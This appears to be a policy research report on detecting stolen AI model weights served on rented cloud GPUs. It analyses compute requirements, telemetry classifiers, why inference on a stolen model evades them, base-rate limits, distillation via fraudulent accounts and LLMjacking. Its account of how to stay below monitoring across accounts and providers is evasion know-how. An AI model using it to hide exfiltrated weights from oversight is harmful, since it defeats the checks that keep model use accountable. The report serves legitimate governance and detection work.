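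A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, which saves calculation but makes batches less effective. As Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains, different tokens activate different experts, so a large batch can require the chips to read nearly all the weights, with each expert processing only a few tokens. For each read of the weights to serve as many tokens as in an ordinary model, the operator needs far more simultaneous users, and their caches may need more memory than one node has.

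The solution is expert parallelism, which gives each chip a few experts and lets it handle tokens from many users. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek joins four nodes (32 chips) for prefill, with nine of the experts that tokens can be routed to on each chip, and 18 nodes (144 chips) for decode, with two such experts on each chip. The drawback is that, at each layer of the model, the chips have to send tokens to whichever chips in the group hold the right experts (*Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, 2025). *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025) calculates that this still takes much less communication than the usual way of dividing each layer among eight chips, which is why expert parallelism can work between nodes as well as inside them.

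*Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (SGLang Team, 2025) gives the best available figure for the penalty of running a model on small groups of nodes. The team, which develops a free program for serving models, ran DeepSeek-V3 on twelve nodes of H100s. As a baseline, it split the nodes into six independent pairs, each with its own copy of the model. It then separately tested a group of four nodes for processing prompts (prefill) and a group of nine for generating output (decode). The larger groups processed prompts up to 3.3 times as fast per node as the pairs and generated output 5.2 times as fast.

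A thief who spreads replicas over separate nodes might therefore lose up to about four fifths of the possible output. The loss is probably smaller in the reference case. The SGLang Team attributes much of the decode gain to batches four times as large, which the joined nodes could hold because each chip stored fewer weights. An H200 node holding the whole 700-gigabyte model has 428 gigabytes to spare, whereas a pair of H100 nodes would have 580, or 290 per node. Much of the prefill gain also came from better software, some of which could run on a single node.

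Other designs reduce the need for big groups of chips. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) runs the part of the model that uses the cache and the part that contains the experts on different chips. The paper lists efficiency at a smaller scale as one of the design's main advantages over DeepSeek's. A single node can also be the better choice for users who value speed above volume. SemiAnalysis ran GLM-5, a model with 744 billion weights, on eight Blackwell chips and gave one user 340 tokens per second, while the fastest result on a 72-chip rack was 181 tokens per second. But the node could serve only one request at a time and completed less work per chip.

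Even if the full penalty applied to the lowest estimate, the 288 chips would generate more than 500 million output tokens a day. To restore the original output, the thief would need about 1,500 chips, less than 5% of the number in the training example. The thief could also copy DeepSeek's more efficient arrangement, which uses 176 chips for one prefill group and one decode group. This would mean renting a larger connected block from one provider, but the block would still be much smaller than the 2,048-chip cluster DeepSeek used to train the model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Someone who has not paid for the training can therefore afford to spread out, even though doing so is expensive for a company that competes on price.

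### A team, a public service or a workforce

Whether 288 chips are enough depends on what the thief wants from the model. One possibility is a team of 20 experts using it for software, research or breaking into other systems. Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple engineers may use up to $300 worth of tokens a day, about 5 million output tokens at the prices of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It estimates that Meta employees average about 1 million.

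Such users often send long prompts, because an AI agent repeatedly sends the model its instructions, files and earlier results. In Epoch AI's calculation, output falls to about 30% of its previous level when prompts grow from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens. One H200 node would then generate about 23 million output tokens a day. The team would need one node at Meta's level of use and five at Apple's limit.

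Some people use more. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of daily users of Codex, its coding agent, within the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work per day by running several agents at once. If all 20 team members generated 60 hours each, they would keep 50 agents busy around the clock. At 50 tokens per second each, those agents would need about ten nodes, still less than a third of the reference case.

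A public service needs more hardware, but public services vary widely in size. DeepSeek served everyone who used V3 and R1 with about 1,800 chips. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) records a year of requests to a smaller company, which had 314,970 users and offered 9,174 models. The company processed 35.8 trillion input tokens and 2.5 trillion output tokens that year, or about 105 billion tokens a day. At the two lower rates in the table, the 288 chips could process between a quarter and a third of that daily total. The comparison is rough because many of the company's models may have been smaller than the stolen one.

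Agents have also increased the computing power that public services need. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, and people used 1.4 trillion. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, finds that long agent sessions now dominate commercial inference. The median prompt in its test set has 140,000 tokens. But agents mostly send text that the chips have already processed, and SemiAnalysis calculates that a perfect cache could supply 99.2% of a typical prompt in that set. A thief with 288 chips could therefore run a public service for thousands of people, though how many thousands depends heavily on the users and the cache.

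A mass service needs much more hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, which it used for its own research and to serve around a billion users.

A large automated workforce would also need more hardware than a modest rental provides. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) defines an agent as one continuously running session. If each session generates 50 tokens per second, the reference case supports about 630 agents with prompts of 8,000 tokens, or 190 with prompts of 25,000. Because they never stop, they would work as many hours as 2,600 or 800 full-time employees, respectively. That is already a sizable organization, although hours don't measure the quality of the work.

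A million such agents would need about 460,000 H200s with the shorter prompts and 1.5 million with the longer ones. At $1.22 per chip-hour, the 460,000 H200s would cost nearly $5 billion a year. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* reports that the newer B300 has 1.8 times the H200's throughput per chip at 50 tokens per second for each user, so about 250,000 B300s would be enough for the shorter prompts. Agents that often wait for other programs would also need fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that all the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running frontier models. A million agents would need between 0.6% and 3% of that memory.

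## Can measurements tell training from inference?

A three-node rental is not unusually large, so a provider would have to classify each account's workload from telemetry to learn what the twelve accounts in the example are doing. In 2026, researchers showed that they can recognize training on a chip within seconds. Their tools do little against someone who only runs a finished model, because they correctly label that work as inference.

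Early classifiers were trained on data from users who had no reason to disguise their work. In 2022, researchers published telemetry from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing system, and challenged others to identify the jobs that produced it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classifiers trained on such data identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. They used power draw, network traffic and the activity of the chips' cores and memory. As of April 2026, according to the paper, there was no known systematic test against customers who disguise their work.

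### What training does to a chip

A model that answers requests performs only forward passes, whereas training adds a backward pass and a weight update. In the forward pass, a chip performs about two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many. For a model that uses all N of its weights for every token, this gives:

inference ≈ 2N FLOP per token

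training ≈ 2N + 4N = 6N FLOP per token

A model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion FLOP to process a token and 600 billion to train on it. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) regard this factor of three as a physical limit on concealment. A customer can spread the energy use over time or train less, but training on a text still takes more energy than running inference on it.

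A provider can't check for the factor of three directly because it doesn't know how many tokens the chip has processed. A chip running at full power for a minute might be training a model on some amount of text or running inference on three times as much. Prefill, in which a model processes the prompt, is particularly easy to confuse with training because both keep the chip's arithmetic units busy.

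Rahman and Tajdari tested a simple rule based on arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations a chip performs for each byte it reads from memory. They measured it in 286 set-ups on an H100, none of which involved training, and 101 of them (35%) fell within the range typical of training. Prefill at high numerical precision matched that range almost exactly. A classifier therefore has to track how the readings change over time.

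The most distinctive event in training is the weight update, which inference doesn't have. During the update, the chip reads and rewrites many numbers but does little arithmetic with each, so it spends much of the time waiting for memory. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the chip's current dips briefly during the update and that most of the remaining signal lies at low frequencies. Training also needs memory for gradients, so Rahman and Tajdari gave their classifier the change in memory use over the first 30 seconds of a job and the time memory use takes to level off.

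### Readings from the chip itself

Nvidia's chips have standard counters that software can read without measurably slowing the job. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of them once a second: core activity, memory activity, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data moving into and out of the chip.

The researchers collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, totaling about 117 chip-hours. The 867 training runs included image classifiers and language models with up to 70 billion weights. The 352 inference runs covered language models as large as DeepSeek-V3, along with speech recognition and image generation. The other 185 runs included physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, the software was designed to disguise the training.

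The classifier works on windows of readings, usually 30 seconds long. For each window, software calculates 166 features, such as the average power, how much it varies and whether it repeats regularly. A random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, then classifies the chip as training or not. Rahman and Tajdari kept all windows from a run together, so they never tested the classifier on a run that was partly in its training data.

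The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognized 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else, which would mean many false alarms across a large customer base. Accuracy was practically unchanged with windows of only five seconds. When Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on a GPU model left out of its training data, it classified more than 99% of undisguised work correctly.

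The classifier was best at detecting training on machines with several chips, which is the training that matters most to a regulator. It caught at least 99.6% of this training, even when the software was written to hide it. The traffic between chips that train together gives the classifier additional evidence, which a customer would also have to hide.

The inference runs are less representative of a commercial cloud. Rahman and Tajdari say they did not test serving many users at once, which is what a public AI service does all day. In such a service, requests of different lengths arrive at irregular times, and the chips mix prefill with decode, which generates the answers. The 3.06% rate may therefore not hold for the customers a provider would most need to classify correctly.

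### Readings from outside the chip

Gargiulo and Kulp measured only electric current, but much more often. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and took about ten million readings per second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 other conditions, including an idle chip. They recorded each model ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training.

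A classifier using these recordings distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before, compared with 55% for labeling everything as training. Accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256, because nearly all the useful signal lies below 20 kilohertz. They also built a second test that checks only for the dip during a weight update and catches some training that the main classifier misses.

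When researchers disguised training to test such classifiers, detection mostly held up. It was weakest for training that changes only a small part of a model, at 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest case. Disguise also slowed training by 28 to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's measurements.

Gargiulo and Kulp's inference workloads ran only prefill. The models processed blocks of 512 tokens and never generated an answer. This made inference harder to distinguish from training in one respect, since prefill resembles training more than decode does, but it left out much of what a working service does.

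The examples a classifier learns from can completely change its verdict. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers to new recordings from an H200 running a small language model. The classifier that had learned from both ordinary jobs and disguised training mislabelled all of the prefill as training. The one that had learned only from ordinary jobs mislabelled 2.4% of the prefill, but it missed one hidden training job entirely. Someone using either classifier would have had no warning of how it would behave on the new recordings.

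Kimpson therefore switched to testing whether the chip's current matched the work that the operator had declared. A program learned the current patterns of decode, prefill and an idle chip, without any examples of training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of undeclared training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

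The method suits an agreement under which an operator must declare everything it runs. It would be awkward in a public cloud, where customers can start a new kind of job whenever they like. The monitor's alarm was on 99.8% of the time while the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference recordings, the monitor flagged all prefill. With a short reference from a single day, it flagged 29% of the same kind of decode on other days.

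A meter further from the chip measures the combined power of many jobs. Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in simulated data from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Two readings per second would be enough.

### Who controls the readings

In an ordinary cloud rental, the provider has its own software on the machine and can read the counters itself. Rahman and Tajdari compared the power counter on one desktop chip with a smart plug at the wall. For undisguised jobs, each additional watt on the counter corresponded to 0.97 watts at the plug, so the counter is fairly accurate if no one has tampered with it.

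On a bare-metal server, however, the customer could return false readings. A regulator who does not trust the provider has a similar problem, because the provider could falsify the readings too. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that in these cases their method would require chips with a protected way to read the counters, a signature on every reading, and proof that nobody has altered the monitoring software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, note that these protections do not yet exist.

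*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) looks for evidence that remains reliable when neither the server nor the chip is trustworthy. An outside party sends the chip a new puzzle that takes a lot of calculation or memory, then checks both the answer and how long it took. A chip busy with something else answers late. On a T4, an older Nvidia chip, puzzles took longer when a language model was running at the same time, and a model with 7 billion weights caused more delay than one with 1.1 billion.

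Another of their puzzles requires the chip to keep a block of data in its own fast memory. If the customer moves the block elsewhere to make room, the chip takes longer to fetch it, and the delay is measurable even over a network. Both methods can reveal that a chip is in use when its owner says it is idle. But a chip serving a model is just as busy as one training a model. The puzzles also use power and computing time.

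A power meter outside the chip avoids the problem of false counters, but it measures energy, not calculations. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and even the values it multiplies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham worked out how much hidden computation this uncertainty leaves room for. Put simply, the limit set by energy is:

largest hidden computation = (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

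Hidden work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free. On Nvidia's A100, the worst-case limit on hidden work was 1.16 times the computation the chip could perform at full speed in the declared number format. The limit can exceed one because hidden work might use a faster format. It fell to 0.059 if the inspector could repeat the declared work under the same conditions and the operator accepted further restrictions. Without those measures, power measurements are much more useful for recognizing a pattern than for counting operations.

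No study has tested these classifiers across a large commercial cloud. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips in one node, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip, as did Kimpson. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, accuracy falls when customers split training across providers. For the stolen model, the lack of evidence about services with many users matters more than the small scale of the tests, because each of the thief's replicas runs on a single node, a size that Rahman and Tajdari tested.

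### Why the stolen model passes

If a provider overcame all these difficulties and ran a perfect classifier on the 288 chips in the example, the classifier would correctly label every chip "inference". That label matches what the thief wrote on the application, so improving the classifier's accuracy would not help the provider detect the thief.

A classifier's false alarms would not help the provider distinguish the thief from an honest company serving its own model on 288 chips. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rate, about nine of each customer's 288 chips would wrongly appear to be training in any given window.

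Kimpson's stricter test has the same weakness because its reference recordings come from the customer's own chips. If the thief declares an inference service and runs the stolen model while the provider records the reference, later readings will match it. The declaration is accurate because it describes only the type of work, not where the model came from.

If a thief fine-tuned the stolen model, the classifiers would detect the fine-tuning, even on a single node. But many legitimate customers also fine-tune models, so the provider would learn only that this customer had started fine-tuning.

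### From the type of work to the model

Finding the stolen model would require telemetry that can distinguish one inference job from another. In *Wave*, Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026) took a step toward this with much more detailed counters, which record what happens during each small program that runs on the chip. Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave separates families of inference workload with 87 to 93% accuracy.

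They also report that collecting the data adds 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time, so an hour of work would take between 13 and 54 hours, which is too slow for any commercial service. The counters come from a tool that programmers use to find faults and bottlenecks, and it was not designed to run continuously.

The paper's public code, sept-usc's *Wave*, performs the related task of checking a claim about a model's size. Larger models have more or wider layers, which changes how many calculations the chip performs and how much data it loads. The program searches for a model that would fit the counter readings but violate the claim. If an operator claims that its model is at least a certain size, the program should find a smaller model that fits the readings when the claimed minimum is 25% above the true size, and none when it is 25% below.

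This could help a customer who pays for a large model and suspects the provider has substituted a smaller one. The check needs only two generated tokens, so someone could also run it briefly instead of slowing down a whole service. The code includes tests on an H100 and two consumer chips with versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen.

Size is weak evidence of theft, however. For the stolen model in the example, a margin of 25% either way covers 525 to 875 billion weights. That range includes DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5, which anyone can download. The ordinary memory counter does not help either, because it shows nearly the same figure for all three models if the serving software fills the rest of the node's memory with users' conversations.

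Architecture, the arrangement of a model's layers and other parts, is more specific. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) tried to infer it from power and temperature alone. They were studying how one cloud customer could spy on another by reading the sensors of a shared chip. Without administrator rights, they took about seven readings per second for two minutes while an Nvidia A40 ran publicly available models.

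A classifier trained on these recordings identified the correct family for 95% of language models and 91% of vision models, along with details such as the number of layers. A provider has at least as much access to the sensors as a neighboring customer, so it could try the same method. But the language models had at most about three billion weights, and the classifier chose among models it already had recordings of. To recognize a secret frontier model, the classifier would first need a recording of that model from the developer.

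Customers can also make this information harder to get. When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported the problem, Nvidia replied that operators should disable telemetry for sensitive uses such as confidential computing. Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference that the hardware disables counters, among other features, inside the protected area. An AI company has good reason to protect its own weights this way, so a provider could not treat the choice as a sign of theft. An external power meter would still work, but it would give the provider only one kind of reading.

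Applied to the 288 chips, the methods would produce these results:

| Question | Method | Chips serving DeepSeek-V3 | Chips serving the stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the chip training? | Rahman and Tajdari; Gargiulo and Kulp | No | No |
| Does the work match the declaration? | Kimpson | Yes, if the reference is complete | Yes, if the reference is complete |
| Is the chip busy? | Monfared and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
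| Is the model roughly the size the customer claims? | Xu and colleagues | Yes, if the customer is truthful | Yes, if the customer is truthful |
| Which known architecture fits best? | Chaudhuri and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3, if the provider has a recording | The developer's model, if the provider has a recording |

Only the last question can separate the two cases, and no one has shown that the method works for models this large. An unfamiliar result would not be enough to accuse a customer, because companies also rent chips to run private models they built.

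Even a certain match would not show whether the operator has the right to use the file. If the developer, a licensed business partner and a thief each run the same file on the same kind of node, the chips load the same weights and perform the same calculations for a given prompt. The readings will vary with the number of users, the serving software and the room temperature, but not with the operator's right to the file.

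Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that went further and recovered a model's architecture and weights from physical signals. A provider that did this to its customers would be extracting content that providers generally agree in their contracts to leave alone. It would also need the original weights for comparison and a record of who was allowed to use them.

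## Why does serving a stolen model look like ordinary business?

A classifier that correctly labels the thief's chips "inference" groups them with those of a very large number of honest customers. Those customers also rent in several regions, open several accounts and use far more computing power at some hours than at others. A provider looking for a few thieves among them would need a test that almost never flags an honest customer.

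### How much computing goes to inference

CoreWeave, a US company that rents out AI chips in about 50 data centers, has given one of the few first-hand figures for the share of a company's computing used for inference. On CoreWeave's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Michael Intrator said it was "materially in excess of 50%". CoreWeave estimates the share from power draw because customers keep switching chips between training and serving, and it does not know exactly which chips are doing which. The company is therefore already classifying workloads commercially, but only for its whole fleet, where mistakes about individual customers can cancel out.

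Intrator also said that customers commonly rent the newest chips for training, then move them to inference when better chips arrive. Demand for older chips was strong enough that average prices for the A100, H100 and H200 all rose in the first quarter of 2026. A customer who rents H200s to serve a model is therefore making a very common choice.

Frontier model developers divide their computing differently. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's computing cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serve customers. For 2025, Epoch AI gives about $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference, or about 40% of the total for inference.

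Industry-wide estimates conflict. Futurum Group (2026) puts training at 41.4% of spending on AI platform infrastructure, which leaves 58.6% for inference, and says inference overtook training in 2025. *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), a paper from the investment firm Activant Capital, says inference accounts for about two thirds of all AI computing. But McKinsey's *The future AI workload* expects inference to pass half only by 2030, and ABI Research's *Inside the Fast-Rising AI Inference Market* (2026) expects it to overtake training by 2033. The estimates probably differ partly because the firms count different things. Futurum Group adds up spending, for example, while McKinsey measures demand in gigawatts.

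Under any of these estimates, the thief's chips would be a tiny fraction of those serving models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equal to about 16 million H100s were in operation at the end of 2025. Even if only 40% of that capacity served models, it would equal 6.4 million H100s, about 22,000 times the 288 chips in the example.

### Who the honest customers are

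Nobody appears to have published a count of the firms that rent chips to serve models, but the available evidence suggests they are a varied group. According to Epoch AI, the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, companies serving open-weight models (which anyone can download), and other kinds of AI, such as systems that recommend videos or products.

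Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) finds that Anthropic and OpenAI run mostly on chips owned by cloud companies. Serving a secret model from someone else's hardware is therefore normal business for two of the leading AI companies.

Other firms specialize in serving open-weight models. Activant Capital reports that two of them, Together AI and Fireworks, have each passed $1 billion in annual revenue. CoreWeave's customers also include robotics developers, a firm that analyzes biological data, and Perplexity, an AI search company that plans to run its next generation of inference there. The trading firm Jane Street added $6 billion of capacity in one quarter. A trading firm has good reason to keep its models private, so a cloud provider can't treat an unfamiliar model as a warning sign. CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that by August demand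 had spread through software, industry, finance and national security.

If one cloud provider turns a thief away, the thief can also try many others. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, expects about half of the company's data center business to come from outside the largest cloud companies. Some of that business comes from companies and governments equipping their own data centers, but some comes from regional clouds that rent out chips.

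Scarce capacity makes it easier for providers to screen customers. CoreWeave had sold nearly all its capacity for 2026 by May, and Intrator agreed that the company now "allocates" chips among the clients it wants. An unknown firm might struggle to get 36 nodes, and a provider with a waiting list can ask questions even if some customers walk away. But CoreWeave was choosing customers it expected to lead their industries, and that test doesn't show whether they own the models they run.

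### Habits of a legitimate service

Demand for a public AI service rises and falls with its users' day. DeepSeek takes nodes out of service at night, and the serving clusters that Patel and colleagues measured also had a daily rhythm. Sudden peaks are also common enough that in early 2026 CoreWeave introduced two ways of renting, Flex Reservation and Spot Pricing, for customers with unpredictable bursts of demand, and both were oversubscribed immediately. A provider therefore learns little from seeing a customer add ten nodes on Monday and drop them on Thursday.

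Companies rent computing power in several regions to respond faster to nearby users and to keep running if one site fails. Some use several providers, especially when chips are scarce. CoreWeave sells a connection to Google Cloud and software for running jobs across different clouds, and says these products have brought it more of its customers' spending.

Having several accounts is just as ordinary. A company may want one account for testing and another for the live service, or one for each department so that they are billed separately. When it buys another company, it usually takes over that company's accounts.

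Encryption is the least informative feature, because web browsers and apps encrypt requests by default and any careful business would encrypt its users' prompts. The provider can still see how much data passes, when, and between which internet addresses. But a text service transfers very little data, as calculated earlier, and an honest service of the same size would transfer about the same amount.

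### Twenty thieves among 20,000 accounts

Even a good test for something rare can produce more false alarms than correct detections. In a hypothetical example, a provider has 20,000 accounts that serve models, and 20 of them belong to thieves. A test that catches 95% of the thieves' accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 19 thieves' accounts and about 200 legitimate ones. The assumed accuracy is generous, since none of the methods in the previous section can tell a stolen model from a licensed copy.

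The test flags 20 × 0.95 = 19 of the thieves' accounts and 19,980 × 0.01 ≈ 200 honest ones. The share of flags that are right is

19 ÷ (19 + 200) ≈ 9%.

The test classifies 99% of accounts correctly, but about ten of every eleven accounts it flags belong to honest customers. This is the base-rate problem. Honest customers vastly outnumber the real cases, so even a small error rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

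Changing the test shows which of its two error rates matters more:

| Thieves' accounts caught | Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3% | 19 | 599 | 3% |
| 95% | 1% | 19 | 200 | 9% |
| 100% | 1% | 20 | 200 | 9% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 19 | 20 | 49% |

Catching every thief would barely raise the share of flagged customers who are thieves. For about half of its flags to be correct, the provider has to cut its false-alarm rate to one in a thousand. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a false-alarm rate of about 3% when looking for training, which is much easier to detect than a stolen model.

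The flags would still be useful. About one in 12 flagged accounts would belong to a thief, compared with one in 1,000 accounts overall. That justifies looking more closely at a flagged account but not cutting it off.

A second test with the same error rates would leave 18 thieves' accounts and two honest ones, so 90% of the remaining flags would be right. This works only if the two tests misclassify different customers. Two tests that rely on power draw would probably flag many of the same honest services. A check of a customer's owners or payments is more likely to add new information.

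Suppose the same provider has 40 customers with clusters large enough to train a frontier model. It can review every one, so it doesn't need a statistical test. If a thorough review takes an analyst five working days, 40 reviews take 200 days, or about one analyst's year. The 219 flagged accounts would keep five analysts busy for a year, and all 20,000 would keep more than 450 busy.

The training run in the earlier example would bring the cloud provider about $140 million, which easily pays for a week of checking. Each of the thief's twelve accounts would bring in only $700 to $1,200 a day, which leaves the provider much less revenue to pay for checking.

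### How Anthropic linked 24,000 accounts

Investigators have found large groups of dispersed accounts in practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models as training data. The companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. Anthropic is an interested party, but Just Security reports that OpenAI also told a congressional committee about similar extraction by DeepSeek employees.

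The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. A heavy user can send that many in a day, so volume alone would not have exposed a typical account. But Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came through only hundreds of accounts, so the average for those was much higher.

Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic also saw hundreds of accounts send variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, aimed at one narrow skill. It then used internet addresses and request metadata, the technical details sent with each request, to work out who was behind the accounts. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms confirmed some of the findings.

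A company that only rents out chips could use some of these clues:

| Clue | Anthropic, as the model's developer | Company renting out the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prompts on a narrow subject | Sees them | Normally does not |
| Metadata of individual requests | Sees it | Mostly does not, because of encryption |
| Shared payment methods | Sees them | Sees them |
| Internet addresses used to manage accounts | Sees them | Sees them |
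| Accounts active at the same times | Sees it | Sees it, as changes in load |

The clues in the first two rows were important because they showed what the accounts were for and, at least for Moonshot and some of DeepSeek's accounts, who was using them. Without seeing the prompts, a provider that found several accounts sharing a credit card would know that they were linked but not that they were doing anything wrong.

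Anthropic could read the prompts because they went to its own service. But a thief with a copy of a model's weights sends prompts to rented machines, where the model's developer can't see them and the cloud provider normally doesn't look.

Banning accounts had a limited effect because, according to Anthropic, commercial proxy services resell access to its models and replace each banned account with a new one. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic still caught MiniMax's campaign while it was running, which suggests that investigators can detect extraction in time from patterns across accounts if they see enough of the content.

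### Stolen credentials and unexpected bills

Other criminals steal a password or access key to someone else's cloud account, run the AI models that the cloud company hosts, and leave the account's owner to pay. Sysdig, a cloud security company, described this practice in May 2024 and named it LLMjacking. In the case it reported, attackers took credentials from a computer running outdated web software, tried them on ten hosted model services, and intended to sell the access.

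Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports that by September 2024, attackers were also switching on models that the account's owner had never enabled. Some sold access to people AI companies had banned or to organizations in countries under sanctions. The potential cost to a victim had risen to more than $100,000 a day.

In a passage quoted by MSSP Alert, Sysdig's researchers wrote that criminals who hijack cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency are comparatively easy to catch because mining uses the processors in a recognizable way. With a language model, the only visible behavior is requests to the model, and honest users differ widely in how many they send. A provider looking for a stolen model faces the same difficulty.

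An extreme burst of requests exposed one case. A single user can make 500 to 1,000 or more requests a day, but in July 2024 Sysdig saw 80,000 in three hours, which cost the victim between $24,000 and $30,000. The researchers suspected that someone had shared or sold the access and that software was sending the requests.

The trade has since grown. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars and underground markets for credentials. *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) summarizes the Google report's account of "LLM mixers", which pool stolen keys and resell access to the models. One mixer charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while legitimate plans cost $100 to $250. Google linked that mixer to someone who made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, costing the victim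 nearly $1 million.

In these cases, the hijacked account has a history, so a sudden change stands out, and its owner eventually gets a bill for work they did not order. A thief serving a stolen model can avoid both problems by opening new accounts and paying for them, which leaves no history to compare against and no victim at that provider. The cloud company sees a customer who pays on time and looks much like the others.

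Identity checks can also miss someone who runs a model inside a hijacked account, because the provider has checked the account's owner, who is honest. Attackers do sometimes use other people's AI hardware directly, as when the intruders at Fireworks ran their own workload on the company's development machines.

### Split deposits

Banks have spent decades looking for structuring, the splitting of deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. Congress made structuring a crime in 1986. Banks must add up each customer's cash transactions for the day, and they look for repeated deposits just below the threshold.

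Such deposits can be innocent. A shop that takes in $9,000 in cash every day produces the same pattern as someone hiding a larger sum. In 2017 a US Treasury inspector general reviewed a sample of tax-agency investigations into split deposits and found that the money was legally earned in most of the cases. Banks and investigators therefore also faced the base-rate problem, even though they could see the exact amount of every transaction.

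Adding up deposits works for banks because the customer wants to hide the total. Ten deposits of $9,000 make $90,000, well above the limit. Adding up computing across accounts would also catch a developer who split a large training run, but it would not expose the thief, whose twelve accounts together use less than 1% of the computing in that run.

Heim and Egan (2023) anticipated part of this in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. They advised the US Department of Commerce to watch use below the threshold too, by collecting figures every six months on how much computing each region rents. A sharp rise might mean that developers were splitting their training runs, or renting abroad for small jobs to free their own chips for training. Regional totals could reveal a national trend of that kind, but they would not reveal the use of 36 nodes.

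A better comparison is with how banks check the activity in an account against the business that the customer claims to run. They would question a small café that deposits $200,000 a week. A cloud provider could likewise ask whether a company paying for 24 AI chips has a product, employees and users. This check is weaker for chips, because a trading firm or a research team may run a model only for its own staff and have nothing to show the public.

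### Traces left by spreading out

Spreading a service over many accounts also creates evidence. An honest company has little reason to hide that its accounts belong together and may get a better price by disclosing it. If accounts are presented as unrelated but share a card, an owner or the address used to manage them, that is therefore stronger grounds for suspicion than any power reading. Agencies that manage cloud accounts for several clients will cause some false alarms, but they can usually explain the connection.

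Matching configurations are a weaker clue that accounts are connected. Twelve connected accounts might load files of the same size on the same day, install the same program versions and restart together. But dozens of unrelated companies might do the same the day DeepSeek releases a new model, since many use the same free serving software with its default settings. A match is stronger evidence when the configuration is unusual or the accounts also share a payment method.

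Each additional account is also another chance to fail an identity check. If every account has probability p of failing, and the failures are independent, then for n accounts:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each account has a 5% chance of failing screening. If a thief uses twelve accounts, there is a 46% chance that at least one fails. The real figure could be lower, because someone who can produce one convincing set of company papers can probably produce twelve. A single failure helps only if the provider uses it to find the other accounts. If the provider closes only the account that failed, the thief loses three of 36 nodes and can try to replace them.

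Accounts in a larger network are easier to link because there are more pairs in which a mistake could reveal a connection. Twelve accounts form 66 pairs, while the 24,000 in Anthropic's case form about 288 million. If the twelve were split equally among four providers, each provider could compare only three pairs unless they shared records.

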